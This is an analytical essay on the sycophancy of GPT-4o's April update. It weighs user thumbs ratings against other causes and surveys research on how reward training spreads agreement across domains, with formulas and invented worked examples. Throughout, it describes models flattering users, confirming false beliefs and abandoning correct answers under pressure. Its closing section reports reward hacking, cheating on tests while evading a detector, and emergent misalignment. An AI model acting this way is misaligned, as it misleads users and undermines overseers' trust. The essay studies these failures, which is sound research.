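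A best man might ask ChatGPT to check a wedding speech that includes a long story about the groom's former girlfriend, and click thumbs-up when the model tells him that the guests will love it. A stranger reading the same exchange would probably prefer an answer that told the best man to cut the story. The best man wants the speech to be good, but his rating is skewed by vanity and by his belief that the story is funny. Because of that belief, an answer that agrees with him looks correct and a warning looks like a mistake. He also rates the answer weeks before the wedding, before he can know how the guests will react. OpenAI's phrase "short-term feedback" presumably refers to something like this delay.

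The same reasoning applies to facts, since a user with a false belief may mark down a correction in good faith. But a user who has run some code can judge it well, so Schulman's point gives no reason to expect the same bias in every kind of conversation. His point was also a conjecture, and it concerned choices between two answers rather than clicks on a single answer. A direct test would show the same answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, which the comparison of Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF did not do.

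Thumbs-up ratings may be more to blame than thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI defended the thumbs signal by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Lambert agrees that people click it in frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up and suspects that those clicks reward answers designed to keep people engaged. The Times also singles out exchanges that users liked. Dropping the thumbs-up ratings might not fully solve the problem, though, because users can give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome correction as easily as to a bad answer.

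### The missing experiment

OpenAI could test these explanations with an ablation, retraining the April update with a different ingredient removed each time and giving every resulting model the same sycophancy tests. Neither the 2 May post nor the system card's section on sycophancy reports such an experiment. The card does say that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of its rewards, but that was not an ablation of the April update because GPT-5 is a different model.

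If retraining without the thumbs signal brought sycophancy back to the March level, and removing any other change made little difference, the Times would be right to call that signal the "culprit". If removing any one of several changes were enough, OpenAI's account of 2 May would be closer to the truth, because the effect would have depended on the combination. If no single removal helped, either more than one change was sufficient by itself to cause the sycophancy, or the cause was something that all the retrained models still shared.

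Removing the changes one at a time would not be enough to show how much each contributed, because the effect of one can depend on the others. In an invented example, the March recipe produces sycophantic answers to 20% of test prompts. Adding only the thumbs signal raises this to 30%, adding only the other changes raises it to 25%, and adding everything raises it to 60%. Adding the thumbs signal to the March recipe therefore raises the rate by 10 percentage points, but removing it from the finished update lowers the rate by 35, so the signal has no single share of the blame. To measure how the changes interact, OpenAI would have to train a model on every combination. The three changes it named would require 2³ = 8 models, and each further change would double the number. OpenAI would also need to train each combination more than once, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

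Training one more version of the model would show whether the thumbs ratings directly increased sycophancy. OpenAI could leave out the thumbs signal but reduce the primary signal's influence by as much as adding the thumbs signal had. If the model became just as sycophantic, weakening the primary signal was enough to cause the problem, and the ratings users gave hardly mattered. If it didn't, the ratings themselves must have favored sycophantic answers.

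Some of this evidence may already exist in the candidate models that OpenAI built but didn't release. Their training recipes differed slightly, so testing them for sycophancy would be an easy first step, though they may differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. For any of these models, scoring each behavior separately would be more useful than a single overall score. Removing the thumbs signal might end the extravagant praise without changing the replies to delusional users, in which case the reward change would be responsible only for the praise.

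## How can user feedback change answers in many domains at once?

According to the broad-signal account, one reward made GPT-4o more agreeable in many kinds of conversation by changing separate habits at the same time. The mathematics of reward training shows why this could happen even if the habits were not linked, and how far each should shift.

### What a reward does to the answers to one prompt

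The derivation here follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who studied in-context updating). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, supplies the score. In the standard formulation, training looks for the model that maximizes

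$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, including any earlier conversation, $y$ is an answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's reward. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model before this stage. The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average). The second penalizes drift from the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ is the optimization strength. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty for drift smaller, so training optimizes the reward more strongly.

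Without the charge, the best model would give the highest-scoring answer every time. With it, the solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $Z_x(\beta)$, the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one answer scores a point more than another and $\beta$ is 2, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A bonus that goes to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because it cancels out.

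To see what this does to behavior, take any numerical measure $g(x,y)$ of an answer. For sycophancy, $g$ can be 1 if the answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. The covariance theorem then gives the change in the average of $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}.$$

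The covariance is positive if, among the base model's answers to this prompt, the agreeing ones tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. The proof is that the average of $g$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z_x(\beta)$, and subtracting the average before training gives the covariance divided by $Z_x(\beta)$.

When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends only on the reward gap, which is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. A positive gap raises agreement and a negative gap lowers it. Under stronger optimization, the gap can predict the wrong direction because the exponential gives rare high scores enormous weight. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other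 10%, the most tactful ones, score 3. The gap is +0.7 in favor of agreement. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, training with $\beta=0.5$ raises that to 34%, but training with $\beta=2$ cuts it to 7%, because the tactful corrections become most of the model's answers.

How much feedback changes a behavior also depends on how often the base model already shows it. For a yes-or-no behavior with starting probability $p$, the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is small when $p$ is near zero. A moderate reward therefore does little to increase a mistake that the base model almost never endorses.

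In these formulas, each prompt is independent of the others. The trained model's answers to a question about a business plan depend only on the base model's answers to that question and the rewards for those answers. Reversing the reward for every arithmetic question would not change them. A reward that favors agreement on thousands of unrelated prompts will therefore raise agreement on all of them, even without a common tendency inside the model that spreads the change from one prompt to another.

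But the derivation assumes this independence by letting the answers to each prompt vary freely. A real model answers every prompt with the same adjustable numbers, so training on one prompt can alter its answers to others. The theorem proves that a broad change doesn't require a shared disposition, but GPT-4o could still have had one.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Assume that within each kind of conversation every agreeing answer earns one reward and every correcting answer another. The solution above then reduces to a rule about the log-odds of agreement, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that agree:

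$$\text{log-odds after training}=\text{base log-odds}+\beta\times\text{reward gap}.$$

The base model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, a log-odds of −0.85, and the optimization strength is 2. The primary reward signal is 1 point lower for agreeing than for correcting everywhere, a gap of −1. Training on this signal alone lowers the log-odds to −2.85, so the model agrees 5.5% of the time.

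The developer now adds a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.4 and reduces the primary signal's weight to 0.6. Users like having their business ideas praised, so the thumbs gap in that domain is +2. The combined gap is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, which takes agreement to 39%. Users who are angry with someone also like to be told they are right, though a little less strongly. Users who make arithmetic mistakes prefer to be corrected.

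| Kind of conversation | Thumbs gap | Combined gap | Agreement, primary signal alone | Agreement, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business ideas | +2 | +0.2 | 5.5% | 39% |
| Anger | +1.5 | 0 | 5.5% | 30% |
| Arithmetic | −1 | −1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The rows are calculated separately and share only the base rate, optimization strength, primary signal and weights. Even so, a tester who tried only business ideas and angry messages would probably conclude that the model had become eager to please in general.

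Part of the increase comes from diluting the primary signal. Even if the added signal had scored agreement and correction equally, the combined gap would have shrunk from −1 to −0.6, and agreement would have risen to 11% in all three rows.

Agreement can rise even where users prefer to be corrected. With a thumbs gap of −0.5, the combined gap is −0.8, and the model agrees 8% of the time, up from 5.5%. This happens because the thumbs signal rewards correction less strongly than the primary signal does. A signal that rewards correction is guaranteed to make the model in this example correct people more only if the developer adds it to the existing reward without reducing the weight of anything else.

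The rule also suggests that log-odds are a fairer way to compare domains than percentage points. In the earlier invented example, praise for poor work rose from 20% of replies to 80%, and approval of stopping medication rose from 2% to 3%. The first change is sixty times as large in percentage points, but less than seven times as large in log-odds (2.77 against 0.42). In percentage points, a behavior that started out rare looks almost unchanged, even when the reward has reinforced it quite strongly.

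### What the account predicts

If the broad-signal account is right, the change in each domain should follow the change in its reward gap. Comparing models trained with and without the thumbs signal would test this. If the idealized rule held exactly, plotting the difference in log-odds against the difference in reward gaps, with one point per domain, would give a straight line with slope $\beta$.

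The domains that best distinguish the broad-signal account from the shared-disposition account are those where the new reward favors correction at least as strongly as the old one, such as arithmetic in the table. In the other domains, both accounts predict more agreement. If the model also started endorsing wrong sums, the change must have spread from the other domains.

The common cause could lie in the reward model rather than in a disposition of the language model. A reward model is trained on a limited sample of ratings, so it may learn a crude rule such as "agreement is good" and apply it even to arithmetic, where users never wanted it. A fair test would therefore use the scores the reward model gave during training, not the users' clicks. Differences in reward may not explain everything, though, because sycophancy can apparently spread even from training pairs whose chosen and rejected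 answers agreed with users about equally often, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between gaps and behavior on factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong guess. One user, for instance, asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct, then scored them with public reward models. The average reward favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On the rest it mostly favored correction, so even within factual questions these reward models did not push in one direction. (The two sets of instructions may also have produced different tones, so some of the gap could reflect a taste for confident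 or encouraging prose.)

The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This is limited support for the theory, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers. Picking among samples also leaves the model unchanged, so agreement could not spread from one prompt to another. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original, but the researchers report only its sycophancy rate across all prompts, so we can't tell whether it also rose on those with a negative gap.

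Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models using an automated judge in place of users. They picked 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, once with a grading rubric that rewarded the value and once with one that rewarded its opposite. No rubric mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for the models rewarded for the opposites.

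The effect is small for rubrics chosen to produce it, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. But all 20 selected pairs differed in the expected direction, and the average difference grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. A persistent reward gap should produce this pattern as optimization continues. The result also means that a developer can introduce pressure to agree without consulting any users.

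Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim, just large enough to keep training from making agreement more common than in the base model. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, but they haven't tested it. In the worked example, the penalty for business ideas would be 0.2, equal to the combined gap, and agreement would fall from 39% to the base model's 30%, still far above the 5.5% achieved with the primary signal alone. The method also requires a detector for agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong, which is much easier to determine for a sum than for a business plan.

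### Do people prefer agreement in every domain?

The idea that human preferences reward sycophancy long predates the April update. Shapira and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, for the finding that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. This overall tendency is weak evidence about individual domains, which the broad-signal account depends on.

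Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, provide the most detailed breakdown. Besides HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they examined Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, about 42,000 in all. An automated grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or impossible to verify, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

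Preferred answers were more validating by a margin of only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, well below the 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. The margin varied much more when the researchers separated the claims by type and validity:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
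| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The Chatbot Arena column roughly fits the broad-signal account. Its voters leaned toward validation in every row, though the size of the preference varied threefold. A model trained on their votes might well become more agreeable about many subjects at once, and most of all about bad conduct. But this preference may not hold for people in general. In the Community Alignment column, annotators slightly preferred the less validating answer when the moral claim was invalid, and they preferred it by 7.7 points on unsupported claims that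 users made about themselves.

Much of the preference for validation is also reasonable, because people should prefer an answer that accepts a valid claim to one that disputes it. Inappropriate agreement was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones by only 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of unjustified pushback was about twice as strong, at 4.1 points. But if agreement usually wins because the user is usually right, a reward model trained on such votes could still learn to favor agreement itself, even when the user is wrong.

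Within a single dataset, the success of validating answers varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, when a user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, the less validating answer won slightly more often (a margin of −3.5 points for validation). In general, validation did better with users who seemed closed to disagreement. A model trained on these votes could learn to correct receptive users and humor the others. It might then seem to be inferring what will please each user, but the reward could equally have taught it a separate habit for each kind of prompt.

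These figures depend heavily on the grader. On 299 test items, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time, and in all 24 errors the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models as graders, the overall margin stayed positive in every dataset. But any two graders agreed on which of two answers was more validating, counting ties, in only 54% to 61% of pairs, so the overall lean is more trustworthy than any single row of the table.

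Nor are the margins reward gaps, since they count how often the more validating answer won and ignore how decisively. Most reward models assume that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards, according to a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}}.$$

Under this formula, a slight preference for agreement can make a model agree much more often. In Chatbot Arena, the more validating answer won 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If people chose agreement over correction at that rate on some prompt, and all the agreeing answers were equally popular, the reward gap would be 0.36. With an optimization strength of 2, that gap alone would raise agreement from 30% to 47%.

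Comparisons can also produce a reward that discourages agreement on average, even when people usually prefer it. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 5% are so fawning that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 57% of the time overall, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, because the formula gives a very low score to answers that almost always lose. This might happen if people usually like a little agreement but can't stand a lot of it.

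Some evidence suggests that people don't care for overt flattery aimed at someone else. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model produced two versions of an answer to each, one more sycophantic than the other, and three paid raters chose between them. The raters preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. The raters had not written the questions and had no personal stake in the opinions, so the results are little evidence of how they would rate answers about their own quarrels. But the results do mean that flattery doesn't appeal to everyone who reads it, and that an AI judge can be a worse source of feedback than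 a person.

### Thumbs ratings from a live product

The closest published evidence to OpenAI's thumbs data comes from Anthropic, a competitor. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. It used an automated classifier to find conversations that could leave people with a distorted picture of reality, or in which they handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a larger sample of ordinary Claude conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way of distorting a user's picture of reality.

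All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers considered adjusting for subject matter but found the same pattern in every domain, so they reported only the combined figures. This is the most direct sign that thumbs ratings from a live product can skew in the same direction across many subjects.

The ratings also fit OpenAI's worry about short-term feedback. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it had drafted and the transcript suggested harm, probably because many of these users said they regretted it. People can mark an answer down only for harm they have noticed, and someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory is not aware of any harm.

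However, thumbs-up rates compare different conversations, whereas a reward changes a model's behavior only through differences between possible answers to the same prompt. A higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show a reward gap. People who tell a chatbot their troubles may simply rate more generously than people debugging code, whatever the chatbot says. In that case, their generosity would raise the reward for every answer to their prompts equally, leaving the differences between answers unchanged. Claude's users did not rate an alternative answer that challenged them, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

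The same researchers found that a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not favor the kind of answer that users appeared to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of answer, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers neither reduced the rate of problematic answers nor raised it much. If a developer added a second signal that favored such answers, a reward like this would do little to counteract it.

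None of these datasets can substitute for the ratings OpenAI used. HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment record choices between answers rather than ratings of single answers. User ratings of Claude are the right kind of feedback, but they come from another company's users and concern a model that behaves differently.

Without retraining GPT-4o, OpenAI could measure how much each reward signal favored agreeing answers over correcting ones in different domains. If it kept the reward model it built from the thumbs ratings, it could write both kinds of answer to the same prompts in each domain, matched for length and tone, and compare their scores. It could do the same with the primary signal. From the score gaps and the weight given to each signal, it could predict where the April update should have become more sycophantic and where it should have stayed the same.

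## Can sycophancy spread to situations where it was never rewarded?

If a model's sycophancy comes from a single tendency to seek approval, or from a single warm character, training should also make the model more agreeable in kinds of conversation that the training never covered. The broad-signal account doesn't require this spread, and the covariance theorem assumes it doesn't happen. Several experiments have looked for it by training a model on one thing and testing it on another.

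The simplest example comes from a very small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, which *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained on problems about greatest common divisors. In every training example the user proposed a correct solution, and the model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem. After training, the model confirmed wrong solutions too. Because the data contained no wrong solutions, it was consistent with both "confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user proposes".

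The researchers could partly prevent this by adding an instruction to each training prompt to treat the user's solution as correct. When tested without the instruction, the model agreed with wrong users less often than a model trained without it. This held on other tasks as well as the original one, so the habit had evidently spread beyond the problems in the training data. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise less when tested, but most of these instructions did not reduce its agreement with mistakes. Praise could therefore fall without agreement falling, even though every training example had combined them, which fits the finding of Vennemeyer and colleagues that the two are separable.

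### Preference training on neutral-looking data

The most detailed study of this kind of spread is *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, in which Blank, Ying and colleagues examined the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and a snapshot from each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

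The DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of answers, and no users rated any of them. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, relying on the larger model to write better answers. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

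Blank and colleagues tested each snapshot with a two-turn conversation. The model first answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of the objections named another answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a change for the worse. (Some of the objections cited an expert or a textbook, which a model might reasonably take into account.)

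OLMo 3 gave up the right answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. The final stage made little difference. The rate depended heavily on how the objection was worded. One objection never changed an answer before or after DPO, while another did so 65% of the time before DPO and 92% after it. The researchers also tried objections that named a specific wrong answer. The model gave way to these 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase, and 96.7% of the time after it.

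The two Qwen models, or "teachers", offer an explanation. In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Suppose that teacher $C$ writes every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward that best explains the choices is

$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $C$ would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_R(y\mid x)$ is the same for $R$. An answer scores well if $C$ is much more likely than $R$ to write it, for whatever reason. Qwen3-32B is more than 20 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to abandon a correct answer, so abandoning it would earn a reward of about 3.1, and keeping it about −0.1. But this reward can affect the model's response to an objection only if the lesson carries over from other prompts, since the training data contains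 almost no objections.

To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues had nine teacher models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, then trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that training favored the small Qwen model's answers, the student gave up 0.6% of its correct answers. With the original labels, the figure was at least 35%.

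The contrast between the two teachers affected the student more than how sycophantic the preferred teacher was. Qwen3-4B gave up only 6.7% of its correct answers, but a student trained to prefer its answers to Qwen3-0.6B's gave up 28%. When Llama-3.1-8B was the preferred teacher, it gave up 45% and the teacher whose answers were rejected gave up 24%, but the student gave up only 22%.

The larger teachers also tended to be better and more sycophantic, so the students might have been responding to quality rather than sycophancy. The OLMo 2 family helps separate the two because its 7B model gave way more often than its 32B one. Favoring the 7B model's answers produced a student that gave way 18% of the time, against 12% when the researchers favored the 32B model's. But Qwen3-4B was slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, and favoring its answers cut the student's rate to about 7%, so the quality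 or size of the teachers probably matters as well.

Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem either. When the user named a wrong answer, the resulting student still went along with it 82% of the time. It also scored only 39% on MMLU, against 58% for the student with the original labels, partly because its long-winded answers ran into the length limit.

### Looking for the guilty examples

Blank and colleagues searched the data for sycophantic examples and found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs contained more than one exchange, and a user corrected the model on a point of fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, the user typically asked for something the model had missed, and both the chosen and the rejected answer provided it. If a small number of sycophantic examples had caused the increase, a developer could find and delete them.

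An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then rated how strongly each answer in the dataset endorsed the user's position. When that position was false and only one of the two answers endorsed it, the endorsing answer was the chosen one in only 10.6% of pairs. If rewards on one kind of prompt affect only that kind, these pairs should have made the model better at correcting people, and they may have. The researchers measured sycophancy only by objecting to the model's answers, so DPO could have made OLMo 3 less willing to accept a false premise in an opening message but more willing to back down later.

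The researchers also tried a filter that didn't depend on recognizing sycophancy in the text. On the test questions, they measured how DPO had changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For every training pair, they compared the activations produced by the chosen and rejected answers, and removed the pairs whose difference most resembled that change. The method's inventors had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior by removing 30,000 pairs. Removing 60,000 pairs from the OLMo 3 data did not reduce sycophancy.

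Blank and colleagues also tried to concentrate the effect by selecting 25,000 pairs that should have been especially likely to teach a model to yield to social pressure. Depending on the training settings, students trained on these pairs were either no more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs or less than 3 percentage points more so. The amount of data made a much bigger difference. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen teachers raised the rate to only 14%, while 75,000 were enough to match the official model. Each pair apparently contributes a little, so deleting the worst ones leaves many others with the same effect.

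A side result of this experiment fits poorly with the shared-disposition account. Before selecting the pairs, the researchers tried several system prompts. Telling the model that it yields to social pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 16 points. Telling it that it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with and validated the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. In this small model, at least, instructions to be sycophantic in general barely increased this particular form of sycophancy.

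The failed search suggests that the cause of the April update's sycophancy could be hard to find in ChatGPT's user feedback. OpenAI could delete the conversations in which users gave a thumbs-up to blatant flattery, but if the rest of the feedback resembled OLMo 3's data, a model retrained on it could be almost as sycophantic. For example, several versions of ChatGPT might have written the rated answers, and users might have given more thumbs-ups to the most agreeable version, even for recipes and code. A reward model could then learn to favor that version's general way of answering, though no single recipe would look suspicious.

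The effect may also occur with thumbs ratings, even though they do not come in pairs. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with six other methods that use both good and bad examples, and all of them produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. One of them, KTO, learns from separate labels for good and bad answers, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers had less than half the effect of DPO. But users' feedback probably contains far more overt flattery than OLMo 3's data did, so deleting that flattery might help more. The experiment shows only that a developer who finds few bad examples in feedback can't conclude that the feedback is harmless.

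All the students in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured only one form of sycophancy, on multiple-choice questions. The effect also depends on the source of the answers. The developers of Tülu 3 8B drew their preference pairs from a mixed pool of models, and the rate at which it backed down fell from 11% to 7% at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen teachers, the rate rose to 27%.

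Still, the OLMo 3 result counts against the simplest version of the broad-signal account, in which each habit changes only in response to its own rewards. It is weaker evidence for approval-seeking, because training favored answers that sounded like one model rather than another, and the student may have picked up a set of the first model's habits, including backing down under pressure.

### Two ways of agreeing with a false claim

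A model that becomes more likely to back down when a user objects may not become more likely to agree with users' factual claims in other situations. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 snapshots from five lineages of open models, most of which ran from the pretrained base model to the released assistant. In one test, the user included a claim with the question ("I think the answer is B"), and in another, the user objected after the model had answered.

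For claims that came with the question, the researchers separated two quantities that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. The lead is how strongly the model initially prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, in log-odds. The push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model gives the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For instance, a hypothetical claim with a push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 5, though it moves the model equally far in both cases.

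Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the same claim had the larger influence on both the released model and its base. But post-training made the typical lead of a model's preferred answer two to twenty times larger. So a released model may change fewer answers than its base even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

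Backing down in conversation came mainly from post-training. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base did, and the released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. This difference helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, because they often measured different behaviors. Like the work on OLMo 3, this research covered multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so it doesn't show whether praise or validation follows either pattern.

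### Training for warmth

The experiment on warmth by Ibrahim and colleagues is closer to the April update, because it changed a chatbot's manner and included an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The training data consisted of 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a warmer tone, under instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy, so the training was meant to change only the tone.

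The training made the models less accurate on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on a test of mathematical reasoning, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The exception was the smallest, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Adjusting for the shorter length of the warm answers reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

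Of the 11 extra points of error when users stated a false belief, about 7 also appeared when users stated no belief, so only the other 4 or so are a sign of sycophancy. Most of the measured damage was a broader loss of accuracy from training for warmth, though the split is rough because percentage points don't add up neatly when the starting error rates differ.

The gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model. This fits the idea that training had produced a gentler character, which would presumably be most reluctant to contradict someone who was unhappy. The approval-seeking account makes no clear prediction here, although a sad user might reward comfort and one who already admires the model may not need winning over.

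The researchers found early signs that the warm models were also more likely to wrongly affirm users who asked for personal advice. If that holds up, training for a warmer tone affected both factual answers and social sycophancy. The effect did not extend to everything, since the warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training.

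### From sycophancy to worse conduct

The claim that training a model in one kind of sycophancy can lead to another is much more modest than the claim that it can lead to deception or to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that calculates its reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and others studied the larger claim and reported that training could generalize from political sycophancy to worse conduct. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that training a model to cheat on coding tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, while training it on sycophancy raised cheating from 4.2% to 28.3%. But they trained these models to exploit a reward model's weaknesses while evading a detector, which is very different from training on ordinary user feedback.

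Harmful behavior that spreads from a narrow training task is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code containing deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result by training GPT-4o on bad advice, using 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not produce such answers.

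Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Unlike fine-tuning, this gave the model no bad text to imitate, only scores for its own answers, but the model still became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward signal can therefore change behavior well beyond the prompts the developer applies it to.

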